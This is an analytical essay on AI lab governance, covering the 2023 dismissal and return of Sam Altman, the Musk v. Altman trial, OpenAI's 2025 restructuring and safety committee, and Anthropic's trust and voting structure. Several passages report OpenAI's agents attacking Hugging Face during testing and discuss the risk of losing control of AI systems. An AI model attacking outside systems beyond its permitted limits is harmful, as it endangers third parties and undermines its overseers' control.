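Altman denied the charge of dishonesty in general terms. Asked whether he was honest, he said "I believe so", then changed his answer to yes when Molo challenged the wording, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. Molo listed the former colleagues who had testified that Altman misled them, including Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. Altman replied that he was unaware of what they had said but disagreed, The Mendocino Voice reported. He also denied having fostered a "toxic culture of lying", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). These answers do not address the specific complaints. A witness in a case worth about $150 billion can't be expected to volunteer much, but the contrast with the other side's detailed accounts did not help him.

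Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had been honest in all of their direct dealings. Molo had also produced documents showing that Altman held investments worth billions of dollars in companies that worked with OpenAI. Altman said he generally recused himself from decisions involving them. Taylor, the chairman, testified that Altman had been forthright about his conflicts and had sent a note listing them before the board updated its policy. But Taylor joined the board after Altman's return, so he could describe only how Altman treated directors who had just seen their predecessors lose their seats. His testimony is little evidence of what Toner and McCauley knew in 2023.

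Taylor and Summers had meanwhile hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI announced the firm's conclusion that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". In its summary the company attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, and denied that concerns about product safety, finances or the pace of development had caused it. Altman rejoined the board at the same time, and three new directors were appointed.

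WilmerHale concluded that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal. If so, the old directors could have kept him, but they were not necessarily wrong to dismiss him, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if his conduct does not require it.

OpenAI never released a written report, though many of its employees and executives had expected one. Altman has recalled that the new directors received oral briefings on the findings, and someone involved in the review disputes his account. The lawyers interviewed Sutskever, but without a report outsiders cannot tell which allegations they confirmed or whom they believed. Zilis testified that the firm's failure to tell the public what had happened was her greatest concern. She has children with Musk and so has an obvious interest, but her objection is sound. The directors who received the findings owed their seats to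 the settlement that brought Altman back, and they asked everyone else to take their summary on trust.

### Why the vote did not hold

Altman once described the episode as a governance failure, because the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work". According to California Insider, the remark came up at trial, and under questioning by OpenAI's own lawyer Altman correctly clarified that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. On Monday evening Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley were still a majority of the four remaining directors, even after Sutskever changed sides, and no rule obliged them to resign.

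Thrive was about to lead a tender offer for OpenAI shares that valued the company at $86 billion. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, and with it many employees' chance to turn their shares into cash. This gave staff a strong motive to want Altman back quickly. It is unknown how many of them signed the letter for this reason, because employees who admired Altman would have signed the same letter. Thrive lobbied for his return and went ahead with the purchase after he was reinstated.

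Employees who had no plans to sell their equity also stood to lose. OpenAI expected about $1 billion of revenue that year, so a valuation of more than $80 billion depended almost entirely on hopes for the future, which a leadership crisis could easily damage. TIME counts the staff's valuable equity among the pressures that brought Altman back. But anyone who resigned and moved to Microsoft would have helped to destroy the value of their own shares, so the staff may have been bargaining more than planning to leave.

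Sutskever, who held a stake, testified that he was not worried about losing it and that he had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. If so, he badly misjudged colleagues he had worked with for years. Some were loyal to Altman. Some may have been afraid of him, since Toner said in 2024 that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support him. Hundreds were also posting hearts on social media in support of him, so anyone who stayed out would have been conspicuous. The 97% signature rate therefore reflects the pressure on the board better than what employees privately thought of Altman.

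Microsoft had little warning of the dismissal, but it held a licence to OpenAI's technology, so staff who moved there could probably have resumed much of the same work. In an interview during the crisis, Nadella said that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". Zilis testified that she found this terrifying.

Microsoft's offer to hire everyone probably mattered more than anything else. It turned a threat of scattered resignations into a threat to move the whole lab to Microsoft, which the letter's signatories named as their destination. It also undermined the directors' best argument for holding out. Toner could defend a collapse of OpenAI as consistent with its mission if the alternative was a powerful technology under a chief executive nobody could supervise. But if the staff moved, Altman would go on building the same technology inside an ordinary corporation, without the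 nonprofit's supervision.

It is less clear how hard Nadella pushed. A speaker quoted in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* called him instrumental in Altman's return and in the choice of the new board. But Murati sent most of the text messages between her and Nadella, and she told Altman she hoped Nadella could "help undo this". OpenAI's executives were asking Microsoft for help at least as much as Microsoft was telling them what to do.

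The directors explained the dismissal to staff in a single sentence about candour and never gave a concrete example of what Altman had done. Murati testified that the directors had not followed a process "that could be trusted" and had not been transparent about their reasons. The staff who signed the letter also complained about the process. Meanwhile, McCauley and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

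A fuller statement might not have saved the dismissal, though. On Sunday night the directors explained all their reasons to Murati. She already knew many of them, having supplied the screenshots, and she still wanted Altman back. She testified that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Most employees had never heard the directors' reasons and might have reacted differently, but her response suggests that someone could believe the complaints and still think losing Altman would be worse.

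The directors had chosen Murati to replace Altman without making sure that she would defend the decision. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see how things would go, did not want to be interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the dismissal, and did not seem to grasp that she was the one who could do that. Murati never told her team that her own conversations with the directors had helped bring about the dismissal.

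Murati's messages show that she was working against the dismissal within two days. She exchanged 78 texts with Altman over 14 hours from Sunday evening. The directors replaced her that night with Shear, an outsider, and the signatories of the staff letter added this to their complaints. On Monday morning Murati told Microsoft's chief technology officer that the board was close to resigning. The directors' worst mistake was failing to find a successor who would defend the dismissal to the staff. Finding one is the most basic preparation for dismissing a chief executive, and they needed no one's permission to do it. It is hard to say whether a better-prepared successor could have held the company together against Microsoft's offer, but one would at least have split the staff.

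### Was the board right and overpowered, or simply careless?

Several people who worked closely with Altman described the same fault under oath. Their accounts are not fully independent, because Sutskever got much of his information from Murati. Both now run AI companies that compete with OpenAI, which is a reason for some caution. But Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, so he stood to lose by damaging it. Toner, McCauley and Zilis also complained about things they had experienced themselves, above all the release of ChatGPT without notice to the board.

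A nonprofit's directors have a duty to supervise its chief executive, and they cannot do so if they cannot rely on what he tells them. By that standard, OpenAI's board had enough reason to lose confidence in Altman. It did not need to prove a crime or even a lie that caused harm.

The case against the directors is mostly about how they reached the decision. Sutskever repeated claims about Altman's departure from Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, and about Brockman's departure from the payments company Stripe, without checking either with anyone who had been there. He suggested other witnesses to the board but never discussed with the other directors whether anyone had spoken to them. When he was asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he said it had not occurred to him. He now thinks the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He also says he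 has learned how important first-hand knowledge is, though he has not withdrawn his view of what happened.

OpenAI's lawyers raised doubts about Toner as well. A month before the dismissal she had published an article that Sutskever remembered as critical of OpenAI and full of praise for Anthropic. He thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board. By his account, she then looked favourably on a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge. The threat to her seat gave Toner a personal reason to act, and the talks with a competitor made the board look careless about OpenAI. But the other three signatories each had to be persuaded too, and Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman weeks after criticising Toner.

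The directors probably had good enough reasons to dismiss Altman but handled them badly. Legally, they could dismiss him on a suspicion. But to keep him out, they had to convince several hundred people with jobs and money at stake, and they could not do that with second-hand screenshots that nobody was willing to show those people.

The directors' failure to keep Altman out does not show whether they were right to dismiss him. Microsoft, Thrive and the staff would have had much the same reasons to want him back even if every page of Sutskever's memo had been accurate. Murati, who did want him back, testified that after his return he still put off decisions and told people what they wanted to hear.

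### No safety incident

There is no good evidence that a safety incident, in which a model causes harm or exceeds the limits set for it, contributed to the dismissal. In the days after the dismissal, press reports linked it to Q*, a secret project on mathematical reasoning, and to staff who had warned the board about the project. The system could reportedly do grade-school maths. Toner and McCauley testified under oath about honesty and oversight, and Shear denied at the time that a specific disagreement over safety was behind the decision.

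Safety was still part of the argument, because the directors had to judge whether models were safe to release and depended on Altman for the facts. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had. At trial she compared making AI models to alchemy, with no clear-cut way to test for safety, and recalled that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. McCauley worried that the nonprofit was losing control of the company just as the stakes were about to rise. Both women acted because they might not hear about a problem in time. That is a legitimate reason to dismiss someone, but it is much harder to explain to employees than an accident would have been.

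After the settlement, OpenAI's board had more business experience. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at the company, thought it had less safety experience because of the directors who left. In 2024 OpenAI broke up two of its safety teams, including Campbell's, which had studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. She testified that she could have looked for another job at the company but left because she saw none that would let her continue that work.

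## Who can hold OpenAI to its mission since the 2025 restructuring?

The nonprofit whose directors could not keep Sam Altman out in 2023 still controls OpenAI, and since October 2025 it has done so on terms that OpenAI negotiated with two state attorneys general. To turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, OpenAI needed California's Rob Bonta and Delaware's Kathy Jennings not to oppose the plan. Bonta agreed in return for about twenty commitments, listed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Jennings set very similar conditions for not objecting, which the Delaware Department of Justice listed in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

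OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It would be hard to prove that the company had violated such a broad mission, so the agreement protects the mission mostly by specifying who makes certain decisions and what they may consider.

### What OpenAI agreed to

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares, Class N. While it holds them, its board has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and can also remove them. The memorandum applies "sole" to appointing directors but not to removing them, so other shareholders may also have some power to remove them.

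The Foundation's stake of about 26% was worth $130 billion when the deal closed, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The percentage has probably fallen since, because OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who opposed the restructuring, estimates that the Foundation now owns 22.3%, worth about $190 billion, if all of that money bought new shares. The Foundation would have the same power to appoint the board even if its stake fell to 2%. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told CalMatters that it was unusual for a minority owner to have this kind of oversight.

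OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or its main assets, issue more Class N shares or, with some exceptions, create new shares that vote on directors. Investors therefore can't easily get control of the board through a new share class without the Foundation's consent. But the memorandum lets the Foundation's directors decide whether to give up the Class N shares.

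Bonta's own rights are mostly rights to information. The Foundation must give him 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the Group's mission, a cut in its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. A notice that leaves out material facts does not count, and he can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The memorandum gives him no veto, so if he objected he would have to persuade the directors or go to court. His office can also meet some of the Foundation's directors twice a year and senior executives of the Group every quarter. The Group must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

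### The committee that can stop a release

The Group's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. Delaying a model's release by a month so that testers can finish is plainly a safety decision, so the directors would have to disregard what the delay would cost. The memorandum does not define "safety and security", and according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has never explained how it interprets the phrase. The rule also binds directors, while executives make most of the decisions about training and testing, so it has little effect if nobody brings the question to the board.

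The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not the Group. It reviews how OpenAI handles safety while developing and deploying models, and a contract between the Foundation and the Group is supposed to give it the right to approve the Group's safety decisions. The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair cannot sit on the Group's board but can attend all board meetings and receives the same information as the board's members.

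Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired the committee since OpenAI reorganised it in September 2024. The other members at that time were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined in September 2026.

Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. It had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and he recalled no resistance from the company. His testimony is the best public evidence that the committee uses its powers. But OpenAI has not disclosed which models it delayed, for how long or why, so it is hard to tell whether the committee has ever stopped a release that executives badly wanted.

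The committee has explicit power to halt a model's release, but a model can do harm before it is released. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during testing in July 2026. Since the committee also oversees development, it could probably halt training or testing too. That may depend on the wording of its contract with the Group, which OpenAI has not published. It is unclear whether OpenAI had told the committee about earlier warning signs.

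The committee's members are part-time directors, and it has no publicly known staff of its own. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly to give away money, and by September it still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Group is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". That description is hard to reconcile with the memorandum, under which the Foundation oversees the Group's safety work.

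OpenAI Group must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. So if the committee lacks staff, the Foundation's directors are at least partly responsible.

### Nine people on two boards

Eleven people sit on the Foundation's board, and nine of them also make up the board of OpenAI Group.

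| Director | Position or business tie | Board |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Chief executive of Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models | Both |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI; investor in several of its partners and suppliers | Both |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a major OpenAI customer | Both |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | Both |
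| Paul Nakasone | Retired general; former director of the National Security Agency | Both |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Head of Global Infrastructure Partners, a partner in a $30 billion AI data-centre fund | Both |
| Nicole Seligman | Former Sony executive | Both |
| David Vélez | Chief executive of Nubank, an OpenAI customer | Both, since July 2026 |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of the bank BNY, an OpenAI customer | Both, since July 2026 |
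| Zico Kolter | Chair of the Safety and Security Committee | Foundation only |
| Paul Christiano | Member of the Safety and Security Committee | Foundation only, since September 2026 |

The memorandum requires a majority of the Group's directors to be independent, but the Group's board decides who counts as independent. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the board easily meets the requirement if only employees are excluded. It might not if commercial ties also counted against independence, since six of the nine directors have such ties to OpenAI or its market.

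OpenAI had a year from the restructuring to find a second director, besides Kolter, who would serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano's appointment on 9 September came about six weeks before the deadline and clearly satisfies Delaware's condition, which requires two such directors. California's condition refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit), which could mean someone who was already on the board in October 2025. On that reading, one of the nine would have had to leave the Group's board. But even OpenAI's critics accept Christiano as sufficient.

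In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the danger to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He also asked people to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, but outsiders cannot verify most of the committee's work.

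The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 complained above all that they did not know what the company was doing. Foundation directors who also sit on the Group's board should at least know that. But the nine people on both boards would have to vote, as Foundation directors, to remove themselves from the Group's board or overrule a decision they had just made there. Kolter and Christiano can object, but they have two of the eleven votes.

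### The report card and OpenAI's answer

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the deal contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but also a "substantial improvement" on the company's original proposal. When the campaign reviewed the twenty commitments in September 2026, even these well-informed critics could confirm very little about whether OpenAI was complying. They found it compliant with five and presumed it was complying with another eight, because nothing public suggested otherwise. They listed three as potentially breached: the rule on safety decisions, the duty to give the Foundation resources and the requirement for independent directors. The remaining four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

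A harsher assessment, *OpenAI Report Card*, followed in November. It mentions a letter its writers sent to Bonta in May, so it is probably by EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations that wrote to him that month asking him to revisit the deal. *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It describes Christiano's appointment as a public relations move made after the uproar over Hugging Face.

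The critics' strongest evidence is OpenAI's dealings with companies that its leaders partly own, which they call self-dealing. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, own shares. OpenAI has also been in talks to buy power from Helion Energy, where Altman's stake is worth about $1.7 billion. Owning part of a supplier isn't necessarily a breach of duty if directors with no interest in the deal approve it, and Altman testified that he generally recuses himself. But OpenAI has few directors without business ties of their own, and the public can't see how they handled these deals. A committee of the House of Representatives has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's dealings before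 OpenAI lists its shares.

The report card's claims about safety are weaker. It says OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but by its own account the closures happened over about two years, and OpenAI broke up two of the teams in 2024. It also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission. That change appeared in a tax form covering 2024, as a nonprofit scholar explains in Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*. The memorandum holds OpenAI to the mission in its certificate of incorporation, which Not For Private Gain found unchanged. Dropping "safely" may reflect the company's priorities, but it probably broke no commitment.

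OpenAI has made no known public reply to the report card. In May 2025, responding to a petition from nonprofits and labour groups, OpenAI (2025) assured Bonta that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations. That assurance came five months before OpenAI signed the memorandum, so it does not answer complaints about the year after the signing. Kolter's testimony about the delayed models is a better defence, though it does not address the conflicts of interest.

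### Musk v. Altman

The memorandum is an agreement between OpenAI's nonprofit and California's attorney general, so members of the public probably cannot sue to enforce it. Large shareholders of OpenAI Group could sue over how its directors balance profit and public benefit, but most of them invested to make a profit. Elon Musk sued as a donor instead.

Musk sued in 2024, mainly for breach of charitable trust. He argued that he had given his money for a charitable purpose and that Altman and Brockman had turned the organisation to private gain. He also claimed unjust enrichment, meaning that they had profited unfairly at his expense, and accused Microsoft of helping them breach the trust.

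OpenAI (2025) asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to reject the charitable trust claim and several others without a trial. In January 2026 she sent the main dispute to a jury, without deciding who was right. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, she wrote that Musk had "considerable evidence" that Microsoft knew of wrongdoing, enough for a jury to consider, but rejected his claim that Microsoft had unjustly enriched itself.

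Musk sought $150 billion, far more than he had donated (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Shortly before the trial, he also asked for Altman's resignation and a restructuring of the company (Daily Journal, *Judge closes Musk-OpenAI hearing, signals possible split trial ahead*, 2026). If he had won, a private donor might have undone an arrangement that two attorneys general had accepted. Gonzalez Rogers split the trial into a liability phase and a remedies phase, and gave the jury only an advisory role (Daily Journal, *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*, 2026).

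The trial never reached the question of remedies because, on 18 May 2026, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They had heard three weeks of testimony and deliberated for less than two hours. Musk had three years to bring the charitable trust claim and two to bring the unjust enrichment claim, counting from when he knew, or should have known, that he had grounds to sue. *Musk v. Altman ends not with a bang, but a whimper* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, cites the evidence that Musk had discussed a for-profit OpenAI in 2017 and 2018.

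Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding (Michigan Public, 2026).

OpenAI won the case, but the verdict did not settle whether it had betrayed its mission, and no court has approved what it did. The questions about time limits came first on the verdict form, and jurors were instructed to skip the rest if Musk had missed the deadlines, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal commentary. They never had to decide whether a charitable trust existed, whether anyone breached it or whether Microsoft helped.

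The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk promised to appeal and called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge". A party normally cannot appeal until the court has resolved every claim in the case, and some of Musk's claims remain. On 19 May his lawyers asked Gonzalez Rogers for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, so that he could appeal at once. By mid-October she had not ruled and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq.

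The remaining claims are mostly about competition. Musk and his company xAI allege that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out competitors through exclusive deals on technology and computing and by restricting where OpenAI's investors could put their money. Gonzalez Rogers has expressed doubt about these claims, given the "fierce competition" in AI, and has appointed a mediator for the whole dispute. A settlement could therefore end the case without a ruling on the mission. Musk's companies also have an antitrust case against OpenAI in Texas, with a trial set for 15 March 2027. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) describes a dispute about ChatGPT's place on iPhones, which is unrelated to OpenAI's charitable purpose.

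### What California can do

An attorney general can sue OpenAI without having given it money. Bonta can take disputes over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without his consent. He also accepted the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information. If it had not, he could argue that he is free to object. But OpenAI has since raised more than $100 billion from investors who relied on the new structure, so a court would be reluctant to undo the restructuring. Undoing it would be harder still after a stock listing, which OpenAI's finance chief has told staff to expect in 2027 or sooner.

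Bonta sued OpenAI in that court on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices by knowingly developing and testing dangerous models without enough safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Both the Foundation and the Group are defendants, The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reported. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

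OpenAI disputes the picture these allegations give. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told NPR (*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026) that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. He added that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to.

As the press describes them, neither of Bonta's main claims depends on the memorandum or the mission. The reason may be practical, since he can build a nuisance case on what the company did, but to prove that the Group's directors broke the rule on safety decisions, he would have to show what they took into account. He also seems to have had trouble getting information. The memorandum commits OpenAI to regular meetings and to keeping his office informed in good time, yet Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena. He complains that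 OpenAI answered with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

If Bonta wins, a judge could order changes to how OpenAI tests its models, which would be a stronger check than anything the memorandum is publicly known to have produced. But Bonta would be enforcing laws that apply to all businesses in California, whether or not they have promised to benefit humanity.

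## Can Anthropic's trust overrule its founders and investors?

No attorney general negotiated terms with Anthropic, as California's and Delaware's did with OpenAI, because Anthropic was never a charity. Its directors answer mainly to whoever elects them, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven. Those four can outvote the founders on the board if they vote together. But the trust has no power in a shareholder vote, where the founders have a fixed majority.

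### How the trust works

Anthropic's founders wrote an early version of the trust into the company's investment documents in 2021. When Anthropic explained the finished design in 2023, it argued that the general public cannot bargain with a company over the harm it causes them, as customers and suppliers can, or elect, remove or sue directors, as stockholders can. Anthropic therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", with votes for directors and no real financial stake.

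Anthropic's trust is legally a purpose trust, which trustees manage for a purpose rather than for named people. Its purpose is the same as Anthropic's. It has no beneficiaries who could sue trustees for neglecting their duty. Morley and colleagues, who drafted the arrangement, name only the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough as able to sue. These are the parties whose interests the trust is supposed to balance against the public's. A member of the public who thought the trustees were failing would probably be unable to sue.

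Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, each for a one-year term. They must consult the directors and the chief executive about appointments but do not need their consent.

The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company can refuse for reasons such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense. On paper, this gives the trustees better access to information than OpenAI's old board had, since one of that board's members learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter. But the exception for customer information could be a problem if the trustees were worried about a particular customer, such as a government agency.

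The trust's only powers are to choose directors and to receive information and notice of major changes. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. In 2023 the company expected the trust to focus mostly on long-range issues, such as whether company leaders had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market.

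### The trustees

Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, is the only one of the original five trustees who remains. He is the chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees include Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who advises the US government on defence and technology, joined in October.

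The trust's fifth seat was still empty when Anthropic filed to sell shares on 26 October. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the seat fell vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. His departure reduced the trust to three members for about two months while the company was preparing its listing.

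Cuéllar's move also exposed a gap in the rules on independence. Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of its management and investors, and they hold no equity in the company, but a trustee can still hope for a job there. There is no sign that Cuéllar was lenient with Anthropic, but a trustee who may want to work for the chief executive has a conflict of interest in deciding whether to support his dismissal.

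Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics who has followed the trust closely, is more concerned about the trustees' expertise. The original trustees included Paul Christiano, who has since joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Before Stubbs joined, Kingston thought the trust was well equipped to handle foreign policy and economic disruption, but less equipped to handle the danger of losing control of an AI system. However, he noted that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about that danger. thezvi thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

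The trustees have to pick good directors and notice when something is going wrong, and they can request resources to help. They do not have to evaluate models themselves, but they would have to judge whether to believe management's account of a technical risk, and none of the current four has spent a career on that problem.

### From one director to four

At first, the trust could elect one of five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money, giving the trust a majority within four years at the latest. In April 2026, more than a year before that deadline, Anthropic announced that the trust had reached a majority by appointing Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

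The trust's majority was weaker than the announcement suggested. Kingston first assumed that Anthropic was counting Chris Liddell, who had joined the board in February, as part of that majority, but later thought the company was more likely counting its president, Daniela Amodei. In May, Jay Kreps, a director appointed by the trust, stepped down, which by Kingston's count left three directors chosen by the trust and three by stockholders. Three of six directors can block a decision but cannot pass one alone, so the trust may have lacked a working majority for part of 2026.

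The listing gave the trust four of the seven board seats. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of the others. The draft filing that Reuters described in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* did not name the third director.

Investors seem to have lost their reserved board seat. Anthropic created it in 2023 for the investors in that year's funding round and later ones, so that their views would always have direct representation. Four seats go to the trust and three to the founders and the public, which leaves none for these investors. Stockholders elected Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital, as a director before the listing. If she keeps her seat, either the trust has chosen her as one of its four directors or she is the unnamed third director on the founders' side.

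Trustees have no equity, but the directors they elect do. In its 2023 account, Anthropic listed payment in shares among the things that tie directors to stockholders' financial interests. According to Financial Express, Liddell and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings each hold 9,410 restricted stock units, which are shares promised but not yet delivered. *Anthropic IPO & Cap Table* (Negi, 2026) reports an offer price of $83, at which each of those holdings was worth about $780,000 and Narasimhan's 176,050 shares were worth about $14.6 million. These sums probably won't sway wealthy people much. But a charitable fund that Hastings set up had also expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering, which would give him more reason to care about the price.

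Liddell and Narasimhan made up the board's safety and risk committee when Anthropic filed, KSL reported. Liddell was an official in Trump's first White House and a finance chief at Microsoft and General Motors. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Anthropic's committee is not publicly known to have the power to halt a model's release. Anthropic's audit and compensation committees consist entirely of independent directors, but the committee that nominates directors includes Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Nasdaq allows this because the trust's majority makes Anthropic a controlled company, even though the trust was created to check management.

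### Counting the votes

The founders hold the Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote, through a company called Founder LLC. Any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote it. Each founder also votes their own Class A shares.

Class A shares carry 49.9% of the vote, so each founder's 3.2% of Class A comes to only 1.6% of the total vote. These figures slightly overstate what the founders could vote on the first day, since each holding includes about 2.8 million options and restricted stock units. Dario Amodei can also vote 4.6 million shares that belong to charitable funds.

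| Bloc | Share of the general vote | Directors it can elect |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) | None | Four |
| Founder LLC (Class F) | 50.1% | The other three, if four founders agree |
| The founders' own Class A shares | About 11.2% | None alone |
| All other Class A holders | About 38.7% | None, unless the founders deadlock |
| Amazon, Google and other Class N holders | None, except where the law requires it | None |
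| Employees (Class E) | None; votes on a few limited matters | None |

If four founders support a proposal and the other three join every outside shareholder in opposing it, the four win by about 56.5% to 43.5%. Issuing more shares, however many, would not change this result, because new shares only divide the 49.9% among more people.

Dario Amodei has one vote in seven, so he has much less personal power than Musk at SpaceX or Zuckerberg at Meta. Any four of the other founders could outvote him. But all six work at the company he runs, and they have stayed together since they left OpenAI. The Straits Times reported that a founder can lose their place in Founder LLC if they leave the company, die, sell too many shares or are removed for "cause".

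The founders' votes do not depend on how much of Anthropic they own. By a rough calculation from the prospectus figures, the seven together own a tenth of the company, and each stake was worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, calculates that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F share.

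The pledge makes the founders' promises to put safety first somewhat more believable, since much of what they would lose by delaying a product would have gone to charity anyway. But they would still have billions of dollars at stake. The trustees have no financial stake, which is the main argument for letting them make the final decision on a costly delay.

### What outside shareholders can decide

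Class A holders have very little power over stockholder votes. Lichtenberg quotes a warning in the filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to stockholders. They can become decisive when the founders cannot produce a majority among themselves, because the Class F share then follows the split among the Class A votes. The seven founders cannot tie on a yes-or-no question unless someone abstains or has left. If they did tie, outside investors would probably decide the outcome, since they would have more than three-quarters of the Class A votes.

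Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have no ordinary votes. If either company sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, they convert to Class A shares, which the buyer can vote. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund that will make charitable donations. Those shares do not vote either, so whoever runs the fund cannot use them to give the founders or the trust more power.

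Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its governance structure could make it harder to complete an unwanted merger or remove directors, and that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders. It also said the structure has no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

Big investors have long opposed unequal voting rights, but technology companies with more than one share class have outperformed after listing. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that those listed since 1980 have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while technology companies with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. These figures do not show that founder control causes good returns, because investors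 are more likely to accept it from companies they are eager to own.

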